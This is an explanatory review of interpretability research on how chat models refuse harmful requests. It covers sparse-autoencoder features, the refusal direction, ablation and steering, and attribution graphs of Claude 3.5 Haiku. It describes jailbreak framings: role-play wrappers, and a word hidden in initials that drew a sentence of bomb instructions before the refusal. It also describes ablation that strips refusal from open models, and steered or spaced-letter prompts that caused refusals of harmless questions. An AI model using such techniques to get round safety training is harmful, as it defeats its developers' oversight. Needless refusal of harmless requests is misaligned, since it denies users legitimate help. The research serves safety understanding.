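# Does refusal in language models reuse the features of ordinary helpful answers? Evidence from jailbreak prompts

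## What the question asks and the terms it needs

To make a chat model, a developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline some of them. A refusal is a reply such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that" to a request for help with something harmful. A jailbreak framing is wording that someone puts around a harmful request so that the model answers it. Researchers who look inside these models want to know what produces a refusal, and whether those parts of the model are separate from the ones that produce ordinary helpful answers.

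A user can ask a model for the steps to make a cake, ask for the steps to make a bomb in the same wording, or put the bomb request into a role-play that gives the model a character, a scene and some rules for the answer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the bare cake and bomb requests as a matched pair. The reply to the cake request starts with "Here", followed by the steps, and the reply to the bomb request starts with "I", followed by an apology. The model may refuse or answer the role-play version. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls the refusal of a bare request "retained" if the model also refuses the request inside the role-play, and "reversed" if the role-play removes the refusal.

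The three replies trivially share some internal parts, since one network writes all of them in English. The harder question is whether a part that helps the model answer about cake also helps it refuse the bomb request, particularly when it still refuses inside the role-play. To separate changes specific to refusal from changes that any role-play would cause, the comparison also needs the cake request in the same role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues pair every harmful request with a harmless counterpart of this kind.

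### Features, ablation and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a mid-sized chat model from Google, this vector has 3,584 numbers. For the token "cake", one layer might add information about food and a later layer might add information about recipes.

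A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a way of opening a sentence. A baking feature would be strong on "cake" and weak on "bomb". The 3,584 separate numbers seldom line up with anything so tidy, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

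x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each d is the direction of one feature and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) uses an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-9B-IT, and about 91 of them are active at a time. On the word "bomb", a few of the active features might concern weapons.

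A feature's label is a guess, often made by another language model that has read the texts on which the feature was most active. Learning what a feature does requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the model's activity to see what behaviour changes. For example, researchers might remove the weapons features and check whether the model still refuses the bomb request. Steering adds or subtracts a feature or direction while the model runs. When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened a set of harm-related features on 50 harmless questions, the model refused eight of them, and in one reply it described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous. Strengthening random features of matched strength produced no refusals in 150 trials.

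### The refusal direction

Much of the research on refusal starts from a single subtraction. At a given layer and token position,

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ(harmful) is the mean residual-stream vector over a set of harmful prompts and μ(harmless) is the mean over a set of harmless ones. The result r is the refusal direction.

Suppose the vector had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 7) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering adds r, so that the harmless prompt at (3, 1) moves to (6, 5), exactly where one of the harmful prompts lay. Ablation scales r down to length 1, which gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and takes away from each vector the part that lies along it:

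x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For the harmful prompt at (4, 7), the part along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 units long, and removing it leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The harmless prompt at (3, 1) also loses its part along r̂, which is 2.6 units long.

Ablation changes the activity on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so one has to measure whether ordinary answers get worse. The subtraction also cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common. For example, if every prompt had an additional number equal to 9, r would have a zero in that place. A feature that is equally strong before refusals and before helpful answers is therefore absent from the refusal direction, however much it contributes to both.

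In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one that performed best on a separate set of prompts. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation hardly affected general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, against 79.9 before the change, and 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems against 91.2. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions, on misinformation, stereotypes and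 conspiracies, are close to the topics that models tend to refuse.

The result suggested that a single direction controls refusal. Later work has superseded that view. For example, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues had also cautioned that the meaning of their direction was unclear, and that it might represent harm or danger. Their formula leaves this possibility open because the harmful prompts are mostly the same prompts that the model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the mean over prompts that a model did not refuse from the mean over prompts that it refused. This measures refusal more directly, though harm and refusal will still mostly occur together in such a set.

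### Templates, and the stages of a refusal

The word "template" has three uses in this literature. The chat template is the fixed set of formatting tokens around every user and assistant turn, such as those that mark where the user's message ends and the model's begins. People also use the word for an ordinary form of helpful request, such as "list the steps for", and for jailbreak framings, which attackers often keep as ready-made text with a gap for the harmful request. Anyone who looks for features that refusals share with helpful answers will always find some on the chat template, because it surrounds both the cake request and the bomb request.

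The chat template does affect refusal, however. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to three chat models without the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. Refusals fell from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent in Llama-3-Instruct-8B, from 98.0 to 81.3 per cent in Qwen2-Instruct-7B and from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama-2-Chat-7B. So refusal depends partly on tokens that also come before every helpful answer.

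Those tokens also help to divide a refusal into three stages: recognising harm, deciding to refuse, and putting the refusal into words (refusal expression). "Deciding" here means only that some point in the computation settles whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that activity at the last token of the request sorts prompts mainly by harmfulness, while activity at the last token of the chat template sorts them by whether the model will refuse. They tested this difference by steering. They attached a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model was to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along a direction for harmfulness tended to flip the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction makes the model refuse a plain request, but here it generally left the answer at "No", so the model became more inclined to refuse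 without rating the request as more harmful.

The expression stage comes late in the network. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. They could read harm from the middle layers, but the change in activity that accompanies refusal grew towards the last layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction. Most of their account rests on that one model. Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of refusals while keeping the decision to refuse roughly fixed. They took ten questions about the model itself that it already declined, such as requests for its hidden instructions, and added the harmful-minus-harmless direction. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens. Ten prompts is a small sample,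 and the result also makes the stages somewhat harder to separate, because a direction that marks harmful content also affected vocabulary.

### Weak and strong readings of reuse

The weak reading, that refusals share grammar and sentence openings with all other replies, is almost certainly true. The "I" that opens an apology also opens an offer of help, and it would be odd for a network to store a second copy of English just for refusals. But the sharing has limits, because refusals also have distinctive wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a survey of how models word refusals, classed 90 per cent as explicit, found an explanation before the refusal in only 3 per cent, and found no hedging.

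The strong reading is that features that support helpful answers also help to produce or sustain a refusal. For example, a feature for "the user wants step-by-step instructions" would help to lay out the answer to the cake request as a list. It might also make the model more likely to refuse the bomb request, since instructions are much of what makes that request dangerous. Feature reuse in this sense means that one feature contributes causally to both ordinary helpful replies and refusals, so finding it active in both is not enough. One would have to show that ablating the feature makes answers to cake requests worse and weakens refusals of bomb requests, including refusals that survive a jailbreak framing. Nobody seems to have published that full test for one model, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of it.

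### Four senses of "separable"

Someone who calls refusal a separable capability may mean that it is represented separately, with different features or directions behind refusals and helpful answers. Studies test this by comparing directions or lists of active features. The usual measure for directions is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Such figures need careful interpretation, because different directions can still produce the same behaviour. In Llama 3, steering along either of the two directions made the model refuse harmless requests, in up to 94 and 100 per cent of cases. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives another reason for caution. In four chat models, activity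 at the template token where the decision falls had only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and the moral content of the request could be read at other tokens but not at that one. The content and the decision will therefore tend to look unrelated, whatever the mechanism.

"Separable" can also mean removable without other damage, which is tested by ablating features and checking the model's other behaviour. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated features associated with harmful content, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 55 per cent, while the model still declined every question about itself and refused none of the harmless questions. Counting refusals doesn't show whether the answers to harmless questions stayed as good as before.

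Refusal could also be separate in the sense that it has its own weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers test this by comparing how different kinds of training change the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the changes from helpful and harmful training overlapped strongly, and it found no region that belonged to safety alone.

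Finally, refusal may be newly learned, so that it is present in the chat model but not in the base model. Testing this requires comparing the two. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between the chat model's refusal direction and its nearest counterpart in the base model. This is about twice the value from a matched chance comparison, so the chat model's direction is mostly new but has a weak forerunner in the base model.

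One of these senses can apply to refusal without the others. Training could teach a chat model a new rule that connects features the base model already had, in which case refusal would be newly learned but not represented separately. The permanent version of the edit by Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with little loss of general ability, but it altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Easy removal is therefore not evidence that refusal has its own weights.

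Which sense holds matters to developers because several kinds of safeguard depend on one or another. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity needs a harm signal that persists when refusal fails. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal, caught 75.0 per cent of the requests whose persuasive wording had got past Qwen2, against 17.8 per cent for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3. On ready-made jailbreak templates it did much worse than the classifier, catching 53.5 per cent against 91.4. Defences that steer features towards refusal depend on the steering not affecting ordinary answers. Targeted training needs a boundary in the weights between safety-critical and task-specific parts. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites evidence that the two are highly entangled in ordinary models, and proposes rewriting the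 weights to separate them more cleanly.

The right repair also depends on which stage fails. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model that no longer detects harm needs more or better safety data. A model that detects harm but fails to act on it needs a repair at a later stage. A developer cannot tell from the refusal rate alone which failure has occurred.

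## How refusal could come to use features of ordinary answers

The refusal rate also doesn't show whether features of ordinary answers helped to produce a refusal. They could do so in several ways. Every reply may pass through the same output machinery, or training may have put old features to a new use. A feature may promote either help or refusal depending on what else is active, or a general trait such as the assistant's persona may determine whether the model expresses a refusal. Alternatively, the dictionary may have merged separate things into one feature, in which case the sharing isn't real. More than one of these accounts could be true of the same model, but they predict different results when researchers alter the feature.

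### An invented example

Suppose that only two features matter for refusal in some model. One of them, h, stands for harm. The other, g, is a general "answer this request" feature, which is active whenever a user wants something done and which helps to organise ordinary replies. The model refuses when the score

s = 4h + 2g − 5

is above zero. These are invented numbers, and no real model is this simple. The "wrapper" in the table is a jailbreak framing.

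| Request | h | g | s | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, bare | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Harmless, bare | 0 | 1 | −3 | Answer |
| Harmful, in the wrapper | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Refusal |
| Harmful, in the wrapper, with g set back to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | Answer |
| Harmless, in the wrapper | 0 | 1.5 | −2 | Answer |

The wrapper disguises some of the harm, which lowers the refusal score by 1.6. It also includes pressure to answer, which increases g and so raises the score by 1. The model still refuses only because of that increase, since it answers when g returns to 1. But g isn't specific to refusal, because it is just as strong when the wrapper contains the harmless request, which the model answers.

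In this rule, a feature for answering requests pushes towards refusal because it separates requests from mentions. If a user pastes in a news report about a bombing and asks for nothing, h might be 1 and g 0. The rule then gives −1, and the model has nothing to refuse.

The example also shows how an experiment could mislead. Reducing g by 0.4 lowers the score by 0.8 with or without a wrapper. The bare harmful request falls from 1 to 0.2 and the model still refuses it, while the wrapped one falls from 0.4 to −0.4 and the model answers. Someone who only counted refusals would conclude that g matters only under jailbreak framing, although it affects both scores equally. Strong steering can also mislead, because raising g above 2.5 makes the model refuse even harmless requests, so g looks like a refusal feature.

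### A test with four conditions

To test whether a real feature behaves like g, researchers would need to alter it in four kinds of reply: retained refusals, bare refusals, helpful replies without the wrapper and helpful replies with it. The helpful replies are necessary because s predicts only whether the model refuses, and a feature could affect s without contributing to the quality of an answer. Comparing helpful replies with and without the wrapper would distinguish a feature for answering requests from one that only handles role-play.

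Replies should be sorted into more categories than refusals and answers, because an ablation that ruins the model's English will also lower the refusal count. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards compliance and classed 56 per cent of its replies to harmful prompts as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive, and 42 per cent as real compliance. An ablation could also make the model change the subject instead of refusing, and a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would not distinguish that from an answer. Counts also miss changes too small to turn a refusal into another kind of reply, so it would help to record a graded measure as well, such as the probability of the word that opens a refusal.

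The test also needs a comparison with other features, since removing any active feature disturbs the model somewhat. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this comparison on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary words and the model has to give the right label. Ablating nine features that were active throughout the task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they instead ablated random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent across 20 such sets.

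Chowdhury and colleagues have the closest existing design because their matched requests cover all four conditions. They measure refusal separately from harmful compliance and check whether the text is still good and the harmless answers still useful. They choose their component interventions on one set of requests and evaluate them on others. But they shift or replace the model's whole state at the start of a reply, or the output of particular components, so their results can't isolate a feature like g.

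### A shared output path

A chat model begins every reply after the same chat-template tokens and usually in the same voice. Some features at those tokens help establish who is speaking, others make a particular opening word more likely, and grammatical features help continue the sentence. Refusals may share only these features with helpful answers, which is the weak reading of reuse.

Features this general exist. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten most frequently active features in a dictionary of 30 million and found plausible meanings for six. Many of the most active features concerned grammar or the division of text into tokens. The same document suggests that grammatical coherence can keep a model refusing once it has started to refuse.

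Kazei (2026) studied the opening of replies to factual questions, some of which the model could not answer, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction split into style features, including hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the first person. Another feature represented the usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff". It was active before every refusal and before 49 per cent of wrong answers.

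Kazei then pushed the model's state along the refusal direction just before it began to write. Of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, 97 per cent now got a reply that opened like a refusal, but only 30 per cent got a complete refusal, because the model usually went on to answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the internal state had about the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers and left 93 per cent of correct answers correct. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins and to have little to do with what the model knows. These were refusals for lack of knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction.

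If the two kinds of reply share only the output path, ablating a shared feature should do similar damage in all four conditions. Without its first-person feature, for example, the model should write clumsier refusals and clumsier answers, but it should still refuse the requests it refused before. If the ablation led to fluent answers to harmful requests, the account would be wrong or at least incomplete. Opening words are a harder case, because Kazei's results suggest that suppressing them can change whether the model refuses as well as how it words the reply.

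### Recruitment in training

Pretraining gives a base model features for weapons, apologies, rules and requests, because all of these occur in ordinary text. Fine-tuning then trains it on harmful requests and rewards refusals. The model could develop new features for refusal, but a small change in the weights may be enough to make existing features respond to different prompts or to connect them to an apology. In the invented example, the base model would already have g, since it was trained on many questions followed by answers, and fine-tuning would only set g's weight in the refusal score to 2.

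*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of refusal can be explained by feature drift, a change in when existing features fire. Even if this is right, refusals and helpful answers may not share those features now, because a feature could lose its old function in helpful answers when it takes on a new one in refusal. Drift leads to reuse only if the feature keeps both functions.

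If this account is right, the features that produce refusals should appear in a dictionary trained on the base model alone, where they are active on other kinds of text. Ablating them in the chat model should also make some helpful replies worse. The first prediction fails if refusal needs features that the base model lacks, and some evidence suggests that it does need them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) studied crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on the activity of a base model and its chat model together. It found that the usual training method makes some features look exclusive to the chat model when they are not. With a better method, some chat-only features remained, including several related to refusal and to chat-template tokens. Recruitment may therefore explain part of refusal, while other parts rely on new features.

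### Dependence on context

In the invented example, g always adds the same amount to the score, and context matters only because some requests are closer to the threshold than others. A real feature might depend on context more deeply. Suppose the model instead refused when

s = 6hg − 4

is above zero. The five rows of the table would then score 2, −4, 1.4, −0.4 and −4, so the model would refuse and answer exactly the same requests as before. The difference is in what g does to harmless ones. Under the first rule, raising g from 1 to 1.5 brings a harmless request closer to refusal, from −3 to −2. Under the second it has no effect, because h is zero. Refusal counts on these requests could not distinguish the two rules, but the graded measure could.

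Results from Hoang and colleagues suggest that a feature's effects vary with context. They took features that were active in nearly all examples of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. They removed each feature in many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They selected features 239 times across four tasks and three types of dictionary, sometimes choosing the same feature for more than one task. In 159 cases, they could not assign any pattern to the effects. Of the other 80, 74 had scattered effects and only three pushed the output in one consistent direction.

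A feature that helps to copy a word has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output changes while its function stays the same. Features tied to fixed facts were more consistent, but only 25 of the 10,632 features selected for knowledge of which country a city is in had a single consistent direction. By analogy, a feature for carrying out a request might favour "Here" after the cake request and "I" after the bomb request. Comparing its effects on the output would then make it look like two unrelated features. The experiments covered one layer of one small model on artificial tasks, and none involved refusal.

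Wrappers also show this kind of dependence. Chowdhury and colleagues divided their wrappers into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations, with each part included or left out. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present.

If context changes what a feature does, ablating it should change the graded measure of refusal by different amounts on harmful and harmless requests. Raising h on a harmless request should also make g affect refusal where it had not before. Equal changes in all four conditions would be evidence against this account, and any difference in the number of refusals would then come from how close each request was to the threshold.

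### Gating by the assistant's persona

A model could also detect harm and compute a refusal, while a general trait such as the assistant's persona controls whether the refusal reaches the output. In the example, let p be the strength of the assistant persona, and let the model refuse only when s is above zero and p is above 0.5. A wrapper that lowers p to 0.3 removes the refusal without changing s. Since the persona also shapes helpful answers, refusals and answers would share p even if they shared nothing else.

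This could help explain why models still refuse while playing a character only if some of the assistant persona remains during role-play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. The paper compared the default assistant with four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories that the model wrote about other people. Strengthening some features made the characters behave more like an assistant, for example by offering help or comforting the user. On average, these features were active in 82 per cent of the default samples and 57 per cent of the role-play samples, but in at most 2.2 per cent of the stories. A broadly similar analysis of Llama-3.1-8B supported the main conclusions.

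Role-play also added a feature that makes replies more vivid and in character. It was active in 7.7 per cent of default samples and in 91 to 100 per cent of samples for each character. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed it, the assistant's usual manner returned. A character in this model therefore appears to be the assistant with additions, and a refusal during role-play could depend on the assistant features that remain. But the prompts were about everyday matters and emotions, so it is still unknown whether these features affect refusal. The researchers also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, so their counts leave out the most widely shared ones.

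If the persona is a gate, weakening it should remove the refusal from the reply but leave the earlier signals for harm and refusal in place. Restoring the persona late in the network should then bring the refusal back. Zhong and Li report a result of this kind for two chat models, but they added and then removed a compliant persona, which they distinguish from the default assistant's. If the earlier refusal signal weakens along with the persona, the persona is one of the inputs to the decision, like g, rather than a gate. As a further check, helpful replies without the persona should sound less like an assistant's, but a recipe should still be a good recipe.

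### Artefacts of the dictionary

Refusals and ordinary answers may also appear to share features because of how researchers measure them. A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature with strength 10 along one also gives a reading of 1 along the other. A strongly active baking feature could therefore look like weak activity in a refusal feature.

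Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features. They are trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately while keeping few features active. The sparsity requirement can lead them to learn features that differ from the model's own.

One possible error is that a sparse autoencoder merges two features into one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when two things often occur together, one combined feature can represent both with fewer active features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single feature for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". In refusals, the first person and an apology often occur together. A merged feature for both might also be somewhat active when a helpful answer opens with "I", and a researcher would then find an apology feature in both kinds of reply.

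Feature splitting is the opposite error because it hides sharing that exists. It happens when a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. A feature for step-by-step instructions might likewise split into one for recipes and one for weapons. A list of active features would then show no overlap between the cake and bomb requests, even if the model used one direction for both. The same paper found that some features in larger dictionaries combine several from a smaller one, so a larger dictionary does not always produce narrower features.

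Feature absorption, which can happen when one feature implies another, is harder to notice. For example, a request for weapon instructions is also a request for instructions. Let u and w be perpendicular directions of length 1, with u representing instructions and w representing weapons. A request for bomb instructions then produces u + w. A dictionary with separate features for u and w needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with a merged feature along u + w needs only that feature, at strength √2, or about 1.4. Both reconstruct the model's activity equally well, but the merged feature has a lower penalty on total strength, so training favours it. The instructions feature then stays active on requests for cake instructions but not on requests for bomb instructions. Ablating it would not affect the refusal, even though u is still present in the model's activity.

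Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced this effect in a small simulation in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They created data from four known features and trained a dictionary with four entries on it. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's entry stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's entry came to include the directions of both features.

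Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to words that start with S but did not activate on "short", which had its own active feature. The model could still spell the word. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the part of that feature that lay along the "starts with S" direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested.

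If the measurement account is right, an apparent overlap should vanish when researchers use a different dictionary. They can change the dictionary's size or only its random starting point, which *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports is enough to change what it learns. The account fails for an overlap that persists across dictionaries and also appears when researchers ablate the underlying direction from the residual stream. Researchers need to run the same check when they find no overlap, because splitting and absorption can hide real reuse.

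This means the four-condition test can't rely on ablating one feature at a time, because other features can make up for the missing one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that a group of features had a role that didn't show up when each was steered separately. Researchers should therefore consider ablating related features together, with random sets of the same size for comparison. They also need to keep the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Hoang and colleagues added it back after removing their task features, because otherwise its loss would have looked like an effect of the ablation.

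## Evidence from tracing single prompts

An attribution graph maps which features influenced later features and output words on a single prompt. This helps researchers choose which features to ablate or steer. Anthropic has used such graphs to study refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In one case, the model refused a disguised request, and the graph suggested a different cause from the one behind its ordinary refusals.

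### Building and checking an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a dictionary of features called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

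The replacement is imperfect. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix attention at the pattern it had in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly on that prompt, although the two models could still compute it in different ways.

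The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the size

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a is the activity of the source and w is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. To take invented numbers, suppose a harmful-request feature receives input from a "bomb" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5, from a "make" feature with activity 1 and weight 0.2, and from an error node that contributes 2.3. The total is 1.5 + 0.2 + 2.3 = 4, so the two named features account for less than half of it. Error nodes have no incoming edges, which means that nobody can trace the other 2.3 any further back.

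Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output, typically keeping a tenth of all nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. Researchers test these by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the reply change as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose and labelled their groups before measuring any effects. Their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between prediction and result for features in the earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in the reply.

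The method has two gaps that matter for refusal. Because it holds attention fixed, its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. The graphs also include only active features, so they can't show why a refusal feature stayed inactive.

### Ordinary refusals and a late one

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues traced why the refusal began with the word "I". Features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated features for harmful requests, then features for the assistant's refusal, which led to the word "I". Features for the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant, which helpful conversations share, also contributed to this chain.

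When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement, though it added a warning later. Suppressing the harmful-request features produced something closer to a public safety announcement. Suppressing the conversation features also removed the usual refusal, and the model opened with a warning not to mix the chemicals. In the graph, the assistant and refusal features had inhibited a group of warning features, and the suppression removed that inhibition. General conversation features therefore helped determine whether the model refused or warned. This supports only half of the strong reading, because the experiment did not test helpful answers.

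The paper describes a similar link for refusals caused by a lack of knowledge. Features for the assistant promote "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The assistant features are also active in ordinary conversations, so a helpful answer depends on other features overriding their push towards refusal. When the model had to name the sport of an unfamiliar person, strengthening the known-answer features made it choose a seemingly random sport. The account is incomplete, however. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked were far stronger than the features' natural activity.

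Lindsey and colleagues then compared two requests for bomb-making instructions. When the request was direct, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. These and the conversation features then activated the harmful-request and refusal features. The second request hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model decoded the word and wrote a sentence of instructions before refusing.

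The refusal was delayed at first because separate features each raised the probability of some of the letters in "bomb", and nothing in the graph combined them into the idea of a bomb before the word appeared in the reply. Even then, the features for making a bomb stayed inactive until the model had restated the request in its own words. When the researchers activated one of those features earlier, on the decoded word, the model could refuse at once. Strengthening features for bombs in general never raised the probability of a refusal above 6 per cent.

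Grammar delayed the refusal further. After the model had restated the request, the features for making a bomb were about 80 per cent as active as on the direct request, but the chance that the next word would begin a refusal was only about 5 per cent. The model had already started an instruction, and the most likely continuations completed it. Early in the sentence, about 30 per cent of continuations mentioned materials only in general terms and declined to give details. Once the model had named a specific material, it almost always continued the list until the clause or sentence ended. After the full stop, the most likely next word was "However", at 59 per cent, followed by a refusal.

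In the graph, "However" traced back to the harmful-request features and to "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops. The new-sentence features would also be active in any helpful reply longer than a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues set them to zero. With attention held fixed, the model still refused, but its most likely first word was "I", at 81 per cent. When attention could respond to the change, the model continued the instructions, with "then" as the next word at 98 per cent. The new-sentence features were therefore necessary for this refusal, but they acted mainly by changing attention, which the graph leaves out. Features of ordinary grammar helped cause a refusal, as the strong reading predicts, although this refusal came after partial compliance.

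### An unsuccessful jailbreak

The most direct evidence on retained refusals comes from *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, a note by Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2025. They wanted a disguised request that Haiku would refuse, to compare with the partly successful jailbreak. They spelled the word with spaces between its letters and asked the model to join the letters and explain how to make the object. Haiku refused from the first word of its reply. Chen and Lindsey expected the refusal to closely resemble the one to the direct request, perhaps a little closer to compliance.

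The graph partly resembled the one for the direct refusal. The model joined the letters, and features for bombs and weapons became active. These activated harmful-request and refusal features that promoted "I". But the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, which had been central to the direct refusal. The word "make" had only a weak effect on one early harmful-request feature.

The general bomb feature could not explain the refusal by itself, because it was more active on a plain question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered, than on the refused prompt. When Chen and Lindsey traced back from the earliest harmful-request features, they found mostly error nodes, so they could not identify the root cause from the graph.

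It did lead to a testable prediction. If "make" hardly mattered, the model should still refuse when "detect" replaced it. The model did refuse this harmless question, and it declined to give advice about creating explosives, which the question had not requested. It also refused an otherwise plain question about detection whose letters were spaced out. But when the initials of other words spelled out the word, the model answered the detection question in full.

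| How the request gives the word | "Make" version | "Detect" version |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refusal | Answer |
| With spaces between the letters | Refusal | Refusal |
| In the initials of other words | Partial answer, then refusal | Answer |

The "detect" column shows that the first two refusals in the "make" column respond differently to a change in the request, a difference that a simple count of refusals would miss. The framing had also made the model more likely to refuse. Chen and Lindsey confirmed this from the model's replies alone, though the note gives no counts. They speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training. A feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features would support this, but they did not find one.

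When asked about detecting explosives, the model declined to discuss creating them. To find out why, Chen and Lindsey made a second graph, for the word "creating". It showed the bomb concept combining with features for naming a harmful topic in a refusal. The model had already begun its reply with "I do not provide", so the next words had to name something it was declining to provide, and making a bomb was a plausible choice. Grammatical coherence kept the model refusing here, just as it had kept the model complying in the partial jailbreak.

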